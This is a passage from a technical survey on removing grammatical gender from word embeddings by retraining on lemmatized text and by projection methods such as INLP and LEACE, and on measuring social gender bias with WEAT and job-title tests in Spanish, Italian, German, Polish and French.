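| German | Changed to masculine, without repairs | 0.072 | 12.12% |
| | Changed to neuter | 0.060 | 48.48% |
| | Lemmatized | 0.043 | 100% |

Matching a few dozen Italian words by hand raised the reduction from 12.5% to 68.75%, which shows that much of the signal comes from articles and similar words. The effect of the other repairs is less clear. The paper attributes the difference between 35.42% and 91.67% to the frequency problem in one place, but describes 35.42% as the result before any repairs in another. The two attempts also changed the text to different genders, so some of the improvement must come from choosing the feminine.

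The percentage reductions have more decimal places than the data justify. The paper gives cosines to three decimal places, and a change of 0.001 in the remaining gap shifts the reduction by about two percentage points in Italian and three in German.

In Italian, the improvement came mainly from pairs of nouns with different genders, whose average similarity rose from 0.385 to 0.421. The average for same-gender pairs fell only from 0.442 to 0.434. In German, the two changes were closer in size, with a rise of 0.020 for different-gender pairs and a fall of 0.013 for same-gender pairs.

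The lists of nearest neighbours changed accordingly. Before retraining, the ten words nearest to the masculine *vaso* ("jar") included *vassoio* ("tray") and *coperchio* ("cover"), both masculine. Afterwards these were gone, and the list had four new words, all feminine: *ciotola* and *scodella* (both "bowl"), *bacinella* ("basin") and *brocca* ("pitcher"). A bowl or a pitcher is more like a jar than a cover is. Gonen and colleagues also report small gains on standard tests of word similarity and in word translation.

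The German result of 100% means that the average gap matched the English one, not that gender had disappeared from the vectors. Measured by rank, the improvement for near-synonyms was smaller. In German, the difference in average rank between different-gender and same-gender pairs fell from 27,679 places to 18,418, compared with 4,149 in English. By the same formula, that is a reduction of 39%, and the figure for Italian is 50%. For moderately similar pairs, however, the gap fell below the English one in both languages. The two measures differ enough that anyone who retrains should check both. A classifier trained on the new vectors would be a stricter test than either, but Gonen and colleagues don't report one.

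Retraining also affects words for people. The hand-made Italian lists merge *lui* ("he") with *lei* ("she") and give adjectives the same form whether they describe a woman or a man. This removes some of the evidence that separates *uomo* ("man") from *donna* ("woman"), along with the unwanted gender evidence for nouns such as "soup" and "journey". To study social bias in the retrained vectors, a researcher could leave the personal pronouns unchanged, since they refer mostly to people.

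### Lemmatizers since 2019

In 2019, Gonen and colleagues chose between *usare* and *usato* at random because they considered accurate lemmatization in context an open problem. A lemmatizer that reads the whole sentence can tell that *usato* is a verb in *ha usato* ("has used") and that *usata* is an adjective in *auto usata* ("used car"). *Universal Lemmatizer* (2019) already came with free models of this kind for 52 languages. Such lemmatizers have since become accurate enough for the major European languages that random choice is no longer the best option.

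Toporkov, Akbik and Agerri (2025), in *Lemma Dilemma*, compared two approaches. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a contextual model that covers 100 languages, on 800 sentences with correct lemmas. They also asked general language models to write out the lemmas after seeing four examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did best among these. In a third experiment, Claude translated the English training sentences into each language and lemmatized the translations, and XLM-RoBERTa learned from the result. The share of words with the correct lemma, in per cent, was:

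| Language | XLM-RoBERTa, correct lemmas | Claude | XLM-RoBERTa, Claude's lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| French | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| German | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Italian | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Polish | 94 | 95 | 91 |
| Russian | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Spanish | 97 | 98 | 96 |

The test had only 100 sentences per language, so a difference of one point amounts to about 20 words.

The third column is probably the most useful for an embedding. Having a language model write out a lemma for every word is expensive for a text of several hundred million words, and the cheaper models were much less accurate. The small Qwen-2.5-7B lemmatized only 76% of Italian words and 70% of French words correctly. Instead, a large model can lemmatize a few hundred sentences, and a small model trained on them can process the rest.

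Toporkov and Agerri (2023) point out in *On the Role of Morphological Information for Contextual Lemmatization* that lemmatizers often do worse on text that differs from their training data. The loss seems tolerable for Spanish, Czech and Russian, where XLM-RoBERTa still lemmatized between 93% and 97% of words correctly when they tested it on text from a different collection.

A lemmatizer can have high overall accuracy and still leave gender marking in the text. If a feminine article makes up 3% of a text, a lemmatizer that fails only on this word is 97% accurate, yet it leaves one of the strongest signals of gender in place. Toporkov and colleagues report such errors in language models, which tended to return the Spanish articles *la*, *los* and *las* unchanged instead of the lemma *el* unless the prompt included an example. Leaving these articles unchanged has the same effect as giving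 *dei* and *delle* separate lemmas.

The conventions in a lemmatizer's training data also matter. Kann also lemmatized only the context words in Italian, and the correlation with gender fell to 0.09, whereas the first attempt by Gonen and colleagues removed an eighth of the effect. The two tests measure different things, but the lemmatizers probably contributed to the difference. Kann's had learned from sentences in which linguists had marked each word's lemma, and it didn't rely on Morph-it!, which lists masculine and feminine forms separately.

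Mistakes on rare words do less harm. Kann included only languages in which her lemmatizer lemmatized at least 80% of unknown words correctly. New words are still difficult. In *NeoN* (2025), GPT-4o found the right lemma for 79% of new Polish words in sentences. But many new words are nouns, and a noun in the context doesn't agree in gender with the noun whose vector the program is learning. A wrongly lemmatized new adjective could add gender information, but only to the vectors of the few nouns it occurs with.

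Choosing a model takes more care for older stages of a language. In *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (2026), GPT-4o reached 93% on historical Greek after 500 examples, while GPT-4o mini reached 81% and o1-mini only 56%.

### Tools for changing gender

Changing a word's gender requires a table that links each form to its lemma and features. The largest collection of such tables is *UniMorph 4.0* (2022). According to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), UniMorph covers 183 languages, and similar tables extracted from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts, add another 61. Many of these languages have no masculine or feminine gender. Tables extracted from texts are also incomplete because they contain only the forms that occur in those texts. If a text has *lunga* but not *lungo*, the program can't change one into the other.

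Articles remain the hardest words to change. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) changed the gender of people in Spanish, French and Italian sentences, for example from *le soldat allemand* ("the German soldier") to *la soldate allemande*. A neural model that generates word forms often got articles and similar words wrong, partly because the correct French or Italian form can depend on the next word. Looking the forms up in a dictionary worked better.

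Naik and colleagues needed grammatical sentences, but the text used to train an embedding doesn't have to be grammatical. *Viaggio* can stand next to *il*, *la* or an invented word, as long as *gita* stands next to the same one. The simplest way to treat articles is therefore to replace each set of singular articles with one invented word and each set of plural articles with another. This keeps the distinction between singular and plural and avoids the choice between *dei* and *degli*. The program can then use the tables for adjectives and participles, which usually have one form for each gender and number.

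It is worth checking the altered text for remaining gender marking before spending days on training. One can count how often each of the few hundred most frequent context words occurs next to masculine and next to feminine nouns. An adjective such as "wooden" may favour one gender because of its meaning, but an article or preposition should occur with both in about the same proportion as other common words. If one doesn't, the analyser has probably missed the corresponding form for the other gender.

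## Removing gender from finished vectors

People who have only the finished vectors, such as the pretrained fastText ones, can still edit them directly. The usual method is to find a direction in the vector space that separates masculine words from feminine ones and remove every word's component along it. How well this works depends on which direction is chosen.

### Projecting out "he" and "she"

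Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues devised this method in 2016 to reduce gender stereotypes in English embeddings. They chose ten pairs of words for people, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The main direction of the ten differences became their gender direction. If *d* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited vector for a word *w* is

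$$w'=w-(w\cdot d)\,d$$

The product *w* · *d* is the size of the word vector's component along *d*. Subtracting this component, a step called projection, leaves a vector at right angles to *d*.

Gonen and colleagues tried this on their Italian embedding, editing the vectors of the inanimate nouns in SimLex-999. Afterwards every noun had a component of zero along the gender direction, so by that measure none of them leaned towards "he" or "she". But the similarities between the nouns hardly changed. The average similarity fell from 0.442 to 0.439 for pairs with the same gender and rose from 0.385 to 0.390 for pairs with different genders, so the gap between the two averages shrank only from 0.057 to 0.049. The corresponding gap in English is 0.009, so the edit removed 17% of the Italian gap's excess over the English one.

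The method fails because the difference between "he" and "she" differs from the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for things. Suppose, as a rough model, that all noun vectors have length 1 and that gender adds a vector *g* to every masculine noun and −*g* to every feminine one. This raises the cosine of two nouns of the same gender by |*g*|² and lowers that of two nouns of different genders by the same amount, so the gap is 2|*g*|². Projecting out *d*, the direction between "he" and "she", removes only the part of *g* along *d*. This reduces the gap by a share of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between *g* and *d*. A reduction of one sixth suggests that θ is about 66 degrees, which would make the two directions closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

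Removing more hand-picked directions still leaves much of the gender information in the vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tested this on English words that leaned strongly towards "he" or "she", which a linear classifier could at first tell apart perfectly. After they removed the differences between ten pairs of gendered words, the classifier was still right 80.7% of the time. After they removed ten directions that classifiers had learned from the data, accuracy was 54.4%.

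### Learning the directions from nouns

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan also learned their directions from data, but from the nouns for things. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear support vector classifier to tell masculine from feminine nouns, using 6,000 inanimate nouns.
2. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary (its normal vector) and scale it to length 1.
3. Use this vector as *d* in the projection formula and edit the embedding.
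4. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

An example with four Spanish nouns in two dimensions shows why one round may not be enough:

| Noun | Original vector | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| *libro* (book, m.) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *sol* (sun, m.) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| *mesa* (table, f.) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *luna* (moon, f.) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |

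The widest margin between the genders is the vertical strip between *libro* and *mesa*, so the normal vector is (1, 0) and projection sets the first number to zero. *Libro* and *mesa* now coincide, but *sol* and *luna* are still on opposite sides. A new classifier could sort three of the four nouns correctly, and a second round would remove the remaining difference.

In the real vectors, accuracy fell from above 96% to an average of 75% after one round, and approached 50% after about fifteen. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan then repeated GG-WEAT, their version of WEAT for grammatical gender, and the pair test of Gonen and colleagues:

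| Language | GG-WEAT before | GG-WEAT after | *p*-value after | Reduction of pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 53% |
| German | 1.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Italian | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 61% |
| Polish | 1.85 | 1.34 | 0.001 | 36% |
| Spanish | 1.83 | 1.23 | 0.001 | 40% |

The repetition was necessary because the effect size was still above 1 in every language after one round. By the end, more than 90% of the 10,000 nouns tested individually had moved towards neutral. For example, the association of Spanish *fuerza* ("strength") with the female words fell from an effect size of 1.0 to −0.01.

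Polish and Spanish improved more than the table suggests. The effect size can't exceed 2, so it changes little when a very large difference shrinks to a large one. The gap between the average scores of masculine and feminine nouns fell from about 4.9 to about 1.8 within-list standard deviations in Polish, and from 4.5 to 1.6 in Spanish. But a strong association remained in both languages. Spelling is unlikely to be the main reason, because Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan found the same two languages more resistant when they used word2vec.

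### Doing it in one step

The procedure is essentially iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had developed as a general way to remove a property from vectors. Researchers in this field, called concept erasure, have since found faster ways to remove a property.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why INLP needs so many rounds. A support vector classifier places its boundary according to the words nearest to it and largely ignores the others. In the example, *sol* and *luna* don't affect the first direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead average the vectors of each class and project out the difference between the two averages, so every word affects the direction. On English words that leaned male or female, one such projection reduced a classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while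 INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. For contextual models, *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* reports that projecting out the difference between averages removed more noun gender than projecting out a classifier's direction.

*LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory. It proves that a linear classifier can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all the classes have the same average vector. This holds for every convex loss, the type that ordinary classifiers minimise in training. The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For two genders, its formula reduces to

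$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Here δ is the average masculine vector minus the average feminine one, μ is the average of all the nouns, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Both this method and the projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues subtract a multiple of δ from each word, but LEACE takes the spread of the data into account when it calculates the multiple. For the four Spanish nouns, the average masculine vector is (1, 1) and the average feminine one is (−1, −1), so δ is (2, 2). The two methods give:

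| Noun | Difference of averages projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| *libro* (m.) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
| *sol* (m.) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| *mesa* (f.) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| *luna* (f.) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |

Either way, after a single step, the masculine nouns end up in the same two places as the feminine ones. LEACE moves the nouns less, with an average squared distance of 2 instead of 2.5.

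Fewer steps also do less damage to the rest of the vector. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random English words. Their single projection replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours, while 35 rounds of INLP replaced 43. They also found that the later rounds of INLP affected WEAT scores much as random projections did. When they removed the difference between averages and then 34 random directions, the scores for English stereotypes fell about as far, on average, as with full INLP. Some of the fall in GG-WEAT could therefore be a side effect of removing dimensions. Repeating the fifteen-round experiment with one targeted direction and fourteen random ones would show how much.

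The number of rounds also doesn't show how many dimensions gender occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that slanting the coordinate axes, which loses no information, can raise the number of rounds from one to two. So fastText doesn't necessarily spread gender over more dimensions than word2vec, even though Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan needed more rounds for fastText.

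### How the association survives a classifier at chance

The Polish and Spanish results look contradictory. When a noun's vector has length 1, its WEAT score is the dot product of that vector with one fixed vector, so the score could serve as a linear classifier. If the scores follow a bell curve, the remaining Polish gap of 1.8 standard deviations means that a cut-off halfway between the two averages would sort about 82% of the test nouns correctly, whereas the trained classifier did no better than chance.

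A likely explanation is that the two tests compare different nouns. The classifier has to separate all masculine nouns from all feminine ones, whereas GG-WEAT uses pairs that are close in meaning. Take again the language with equal numbers of tools and places, where 80% of the tools but only 20% of the places are masculine. Let each vector have one number for topic, 1 for tools and −1 for places, and one for gender, 0.2 for masculine and −0.2 for feminine. The average masculine vector is then (0.6, 0.2) and the average feminine one is (−0.6, −0.2). The difference between them is mostly topic. Projecting it out leaves all the nouns on a single line, in these positions:

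| | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.13 | −0.51 |
| Places | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Both genders now have an average position of 0, so a classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than chance. But within each topic, masculine and feminine nouns are still 0.38 apart, close to the original 0.40. The projection has mainly removed the difference between tools and places.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is general. If two properties such as topic and gender are associated, no edit can keep a linear signal of the topic while hiding gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each topic. They tested LEACE on four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In every model, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups, and the difference between the overall and within-group results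 was larger when the attributes were more strongly associated.

Gender and meaning are much less closely related in real languages than in the example, so this may account for only part of the Polish and Spanish results. It could also help explain why the pair gap closed by only 21% to 61%, since many pairs in that test are related in meaning too. Another possible explanation is that the nouns in GG-WEAT differ from the 6,000 used for training, for example in frequency. An edit that equalises the averages for one set of nouns may not equalise them for another. For the same reason, He and colleagues point out that chance-level accuracy on the data used to fit LEACE does not show that a classifier would also be at chance on new data.

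As a remedy, He and colleagues propose removing the difference between averages within each group. For nouns, one could similarly average the differences between many pairs of masculine and feminine nouns with similar meanings, then test the result on other pairs. In the example, this would remove the number for gender and leave the one for topic, which is worth keeping. A classifier could still use topic to predict the gender of 80% of the nouns correctly.

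Linear methods also leave information that more flexible classifiers can use. After 35 rounds of INLP on the English words, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network that still predicted the words' original lean correctly 85% of the time. Words for professions also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Searches for similar words depend on these neighbours, and making two averages equal doesn't necessarily mix the words around them.

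Recent work has tried to close this gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection meant to match the classes' whole distributions, not just their averages. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can remain once a concept is completely erased. Its method guarantees perfect erasure only if the vectors take a limited number of values whose probabilities the user knows, and those probabilities are hard to estimate from a sample as small as a few thousand nouns in 300 dimensions.

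### Languages with three genders

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained their classifiers only on masculine and feminine nouns, although German and Polish also have a neuter. Suppose the average masculine noun is at (1, 0), the average feminine one at (−1, 0) and the average neuter one at (0, 1). Projecting out the difference between masculine and feminine moves the first two averages to (0, 0) but leaves the neuter at (0, 1), so neuter nouns would still resemble one another more than they should.

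German had the lowest remaining GG-WEAT value but the smallest reduction in the pair test. This may be because GG-WEAT compares only masculine and feminine nouns, while the pair test also includes neuter ones. If the three genders were equally common and the pairs random, two thirds of the pairs with different genders would contain a neuter noun.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that treating gender as binary may also have left some of the signal in Polish. That can't fully explain the poor results, since Spanish has no neuter nouns and German gave the lowest value of all.

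The general methods can also handle three genders. The average vectors of three classes form a triangle, so removing two directions is enough to make them coincide. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did this for English words that leaned male, female or neither, and a classifier's accuracy fell to 34%, where guessing gives 33%. *LEACE* covers any number of classes with one formula. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the classifier above chance. For German or Polish, the user only has to add neuter nouns to the list and label them as a third class.

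### Retraining or editing

By the same formula, retraining reduced the pair gap by 92% in Italian and 100% in German, while editing reduced it by 61% and 21%. The comparison is loose because the embeddings came from different programs and texts. Still, retraining addresses the cause, and lemmatizing the context words removes neuter marking along with the rest. Retraining is the better choice for anyone who has the text and a good lemmatizer, especially for Spanish and Polish, where fifteen rounds of editing left a strong association.

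Editing makes sense when the training text is unavailable, or when the finished vectors come from far more text than the user could process. It requires a few thousand inanimate nouns with their genders, but no lemmatizer. The same formula also works on the vectors fastText builds for words absent from its training text, whereas a retrained word2vec embedding has no vectors for such words. LEACE is a better starting point than fifteen rounds of classifiers, because it makes the genders' average vectors equal with a smaller change. The user should then repeat GG-WEAT and the pair test on nouns not used in the fitting.

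Words for people need separate treatment. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that projection may not suit languages with grammatical gender, because words for women are nearly always grammatically feminine too, and an edit can remove both properties together. An ordinary projection can be applied only to nouns for things, leaving "mother" and "father" unchanged. The edited nouns then have no component along *d*, so the component of "mother" along *d* adds nothing to its dot product with them. It is also worth keeping a copy of the original vectors for programs that need the nouns' grammatical gender.

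## Measuring social gender bias in a gendered language

An auditor looking for stereotypes in Spanish vectors might use WEAT to test whether science words lie closer to words for men than humanities words do. A positive difference between the two lists would mean that science leans male. But if one list has more feminine nouns than the other, the test partly measures grammar, and the result can even have the wrong sign.

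### How unbalanced lists reverse a result

Suppose that a stereotype moves every science word *b* = 0.01 towards the male anchor words and every humanities word equally far towards the female ones, and that grammatical gender moves every masculine noun *g* = 0.04 towards the male words and every feminine noun equally far towards the female ones. Each list has eight words. Six of the science words are feminine, compared with two of the humanities words.

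| | Masculine word | Feminine word | Average, these lists | Average, four of each gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | *b* + *g* = 0.05 | *b* − *g* = −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Humanities | −*b* + *g* = 0.03 | −*b* − *g* = −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Difference | | | −0.02 | 0.02 |

With the unbalanced lists the difference is 2*b* − *g* = −0.02, so science seems to lean female. With balanced lists the grammar terms cancel and the difference is 2*b* = 0.02. In general, if *f*_S and *f*_H are the shares of feminine words in the science and humanities lists, the difference is

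$$\Delta=2b-2g\,(f_S-f_H)$$

Both lists must have the same share of feminine words, but that share doesn't have to be half. An auditor can therefore compare feminine science words with feminine humanities words and leave out the masculine ones.

Balancing corrects the average, but grammar still spreads out the words within each list, so the effect size in the balanced example is only 0.49, whereas without grammar it would be 2. The permutation test also becomes less sensitive, because most random splits of the 16 words put more feminine words in one list than in the other. Of the 12,870 possible splits, 3,010 give a difference at least as large as the real one, so *p* is 0.23. If the program shuffles words only within each gender, there are 4,900 splits, and only the real one gives a difference of at least 0.02, so *p* falls to 0.0002. Real words also vary for other reasons, so the improvement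 would be smaller in practice.

### Science words in Polish and Spanish

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan found such a reversal in pre-trained fastText vectors. Science words were more strongly associated with women than humanities words were, in both Polish (effect size −0.26) and Spanish (−0.32).

The word lists explain at least part of this. All 18 science words are feminine in both languages. The Spanish humanities list has 13 feminine entries and four masculine ones: *baile* ("dance"), *dibujo* ("drawing") and *periodismo* ("journalism"), which appears twice. The remaining word, *arte*, can be either. The Polish list has 12 feminine, three masculine and three neuter words. If words that are neuter or can be either gender count as zero, the difference is 2*b* − *g*/2 in both languages. Grammar would then have to be more than four times as strong as the stereotype to reverse the sign.

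Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan repeated the test after removing grammatical gender by iterative projection. They also compared career words with family words, using boys' and girls' first names as anchors. The effect sizes were:

| Language | Science, before | Science, after | *p* after | Career, before | Career, after | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
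| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 0.001 |

All ten values rose, by 0.24 on average. After the removal, the career stereotype was significant in all five languages, but the science stereotype was significant only in German. English had effect sizes of 0.88 for science and 1.66 for careers. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan point out that the science results may be weaker partly because men have historically dominated the humanities too.

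Removing grammatical gender can raise a test's effect size even if grammar wasn't masking a stereotype, because it also reduces the spread of the scores. In Polish, it raised the effect sizes of two tests unrelated to men and women. The effect size for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones rose by 0.34, and that of a similar test with musical instruments and weapons rose by 0.48. Both increases are larger than those in the two Polish gender tests. In the other four languages, these control tests changed by at most 0.07, so a general improvement in the vectors is less likely to explain any increases in the gender tests there.

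A gender imbalance in the word lists also doesn't always reverse the result. Four of the six Spanish career words are feminine and one is masculine, while the family list has two of each, so the difference is again 2*b* − *g*/2, but the effect size was 1.31 before any correction. The career stereotype is probably much stronger than the science one. Grammatical gender may also affect a noun's similarity to first names less than its similarity to words such as "mother".

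### Implicit-association scores as a yardstick

To decide whether the corrected values were more accurate, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compared them with results of the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They counted a value as correct if it had the same sign as the IAT result for that country or language.

This is a weak check because the IAT results for these five languages are all positive, ranging from 0.33 to 0.49 for science and from 0.35 to 0.41 for careers. Any procedure that raises the WEAT values will therefore seem to make them more accurate, and an auditor who relies on this check can never find that a language's texts lack the stereotype.

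The IAT also has weaknesses. The career figures come from *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020). Participants took the test in English, even in countries where most people speak another language. Their results correlated only weakly (0.16) with how strongly they said they associated men with careers. Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that critics have questioned the test's reliability and its relevance to behaviour, although country averages are more stable than individual results.

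The Polish and Spanish science values, which end near zero, are especially hard to judge. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan note that women made up 46% of scientists and engineers in Poland and 47% in Spain in 2021, more than in the other three countries, so the stereotype may really be weak there. But Poland has the strongest science stereotype of the five on the IAT, which they treat as the ground truth.

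Leftover grammatical gender is at least as likely an explanation. In these two languages, masculine and feminine nouns for things still differed strongly after the removal, and the science lists were still entirely feminine, so the values near zero are not evidence that the stereotype is absent. A simple next step would be to compare the feminine science words with only the feminine humanities words. Masculine words such as *laboratorio* ("laboratory") are also worth testing, because McCurdy and Serbetçi found that topic mattered among feminine nouns but not among masculine ones.

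### Job titles with two forms

Nouns for people need a different test. English "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, so a vector that leans towards "woman" reflects an association, not the word's definition. Spanish *enfermera* means a female nurse, so its vector should lie nearer to *mujer* ("woman") than to *hombre* ("man"). Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, therefore don't count this difference as bias. They compare how far *enfermera* leans towards women with how far the masculine form, *enfermero*, leans towards men.

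Zhou and colleagues first separated semantic gender from grammatical gender in fastText vectors. They used pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer* to make a first estimate of the semantic direction, and a linear classifier trained on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns to find the grammatical one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees, which is close to the 66 degrees that the Italian results of Gonen and colleagues imply. Zhou and colleagues then projected the grammatical direction out of the first estimate, which left a semantic direction at right angles to the grammatical one.

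Suppose that, in two dimensions, the grammatical gender direction is (1, 0) and the first estimate of the social gender direction is (0.389, 0.921). A feminine noun that names a thing and has the vector (−0.2, 0) scores −0.08 along the first estimate, although its only gender is grammatical. Removing the grammatical component from the estimate gives the corrected direction (0, 0.921), along which the noun scores 0.

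In the Spanish vectors, most of the plotted inanimate nouns, such as "map" and "spoon", lay near zero on the corrected direction. The masculine and feminine forms of job titles lay on opposite sides of zero, with the feminine forms further away. The correction may not fully separate grammatical gender from social gender, because the nouns used to find the grammatical direction included some for people, such as "woman".

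To measure the asymmetry, Zhou and colleagues take the WEAT scores *s* of the masculine form *w*_m and the feminine form *w*_f and compare their sizes:

$$b_w=\Big|\,|s(w_m)|-|s(w_f)|\,\Big|$$

If *doctor* scores 0.05 and *doctora* −0.12, the result is 0.07. But the outer absolute-value bars remove the direction of the bias. Suppose *enfermero* ("nurse") scores 0.05 and *enfermera* −0.15, while *ingeniero* ("engineer") scores 0.15 and *ingeniera* −0.05. Both pairs get 0.10, although the words for nurse lean female and the words for engineer lean male. Without the outer bars, the results are −0.10 and 0.10. Zhou and colleagues used this signed version to compare Spanish occupations with English ones and found a rank correlation of 0.45.

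For each list of occupations, they summed the scores of the masculine forms and of the feminine forms and compared the sizes of the two totals. The difference was 3.69 for 58 Spanish occupations and 2.34 for 23 French ones, and both were highly significant. But these totals grow with the number of occupations, and the average asymmetry per occupation was larger in French (about 0.10) than in Spanish (about 0.06).

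Zhou and colleagues then moved the two forms of each title along the semantic direction until both were equally far from zero. This reduced the differences to 0.31 in Spanish and 0.24 in French, and neither was significant. The drop is unsurprising, since the correction equalises almost the same quantity that the test measures. They acknowledge that other traces of bias may remain.

An asymmetry between the vectors of *abogado* and *abogada*, the masculine and feminine words for "lawyer", may be a sign of bias, but ordinary usage can also produce it. Spanish speakers use the masculine form for lawyers in general as well as for men, so its vector should lie nearer to the midpoint between male and female than that of *abogada*, even in texts without prejudice. The feminine form may also be rarer, which can affect its vector. An asymmetry that nearly all occupations share could easily come from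 the generic use of the masculine. An asymmetry that is much larger for engineers than for teachers is better evidence of a stereotype.

### Spanish and English in one space

Developers often align the vectors of two languages so that translations lie close together. When Spanish and English are aligned this way, "lawyer" is nearer to *abogado* than to *abogada*, while "nurse" is nearer to *enfermera* than to *enfermero*. Zhou and colleagues removed the gender direction from the English vectors and aligned the languages again. In the examples they plotted, the masculine Spanish forms were now nearer to the English words. English stereotypes therefore can't be the only cause of the unequal distances.

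They measured the inequality with analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to ...". *Buena* is the feminine form of "good", so the answer should be *doctora*. A program ranks all Spanish words as possible answers, and the correct one earns 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average points were:

| | Masculine answers | Feminine answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
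| Spanish, original | 0.694 | 0.207 | 0.487 |
| Spanish, corrected | 0.640 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| French, original | 0.655 | 0.166 | 0.489 |
| French, corrected | 0.639 | 0.313 | 0.327 |

The original feminine score in Spanish is about what a program would get if it always ranked the correct answer fifth. The most successful method, which produced the corrected figures, removes gender from the English vectors, aligns the languages and then makes the two forms of each job title symmetrical. It closed 39% of the gap in Spanish and 33% in French. Correcting only the English vectors before alignment closed about a fifth of the gap in each language.

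### Comparing stereotypes across languages

English has one word for "scientist" and German has two, so a comparison needs a way to combine the German forms. In *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?*, Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with 32 occupations in Wikipedia word vectors for nine languages. On their scale, where positive values lean female, the masculine *Wissenschaftler* scored −0.06 and the feminine *Wissenschaftlerin* 0.32. The plain average is 0.13, which leans female. Weighting the scores by frequency gives −0.04, which leans male, because the masculine form occurred 32,467 times and the feminine form only 1,354 times.

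Matthews and colleagues recommend the weighted average because it produced similar patterns in languages with and without grammatical gender. But 96% of the occurrences are masculine, so the result mostly reflects how often each form appears. The two counts show this more directly, and an auditor should report them beside the separate scores.

Lewis and Lupyan tested whether people hold a stronger career stereotype when the word vectors for their language show a stronger one. They used IAT results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. Across 25 languages, the two measures correlated at 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.74) when the vectors were trained on Wikipedia.

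They controlled for grammatical gender where a career or family word had two forms. With "children", for example, they compared *hombre* with *niños* and *mujer* with *niñas*, so that grammatical gender would affect both comparisons equally. Their methods section describes no such step for words with only one form, such as *oficina* ("office"), which is always feminine. A gendered language's score therefore depends partly on the genders of its eight career and eight family words.

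Such errors are more likely to weaken a correlation than to create one, so the overall result may still be sound. But related languages often share noun genders, so they can share the same errors. The position of a single gendered language in the comparison is much less reliable than the overall result.

In their data on job titles, the share of a language's titles with separate male and female forms correlated at 0.77 with how strongly the titles' vectors leaned towards one sex. Much of that correlation follows from the words' definitions, just as *enfermera* must lie near *mujer*. The same share's correlation of 0.57 with speakers' IAT results is more informative. Those results did not differ detectably between speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender and speakers of the other 13, so having grammatical gender doesn't predict a stronger stereotype.

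Rankings based on a whole vocabulary are harder to trust. In a student paper, *Gender bias in word embeddings of different languages*, Raymakers (2020) compared every word in 26 languages with the translations of "male" and "female". With this method, the average for a gendered language depends on how many of its words are feminine. But Finnish and Basque, which do not divide nouns into masculine and feminine, came out at opposite ends of one ranking. Using a single pair of anchor words is probably another source of error.

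### Benchmarks for multilingual models

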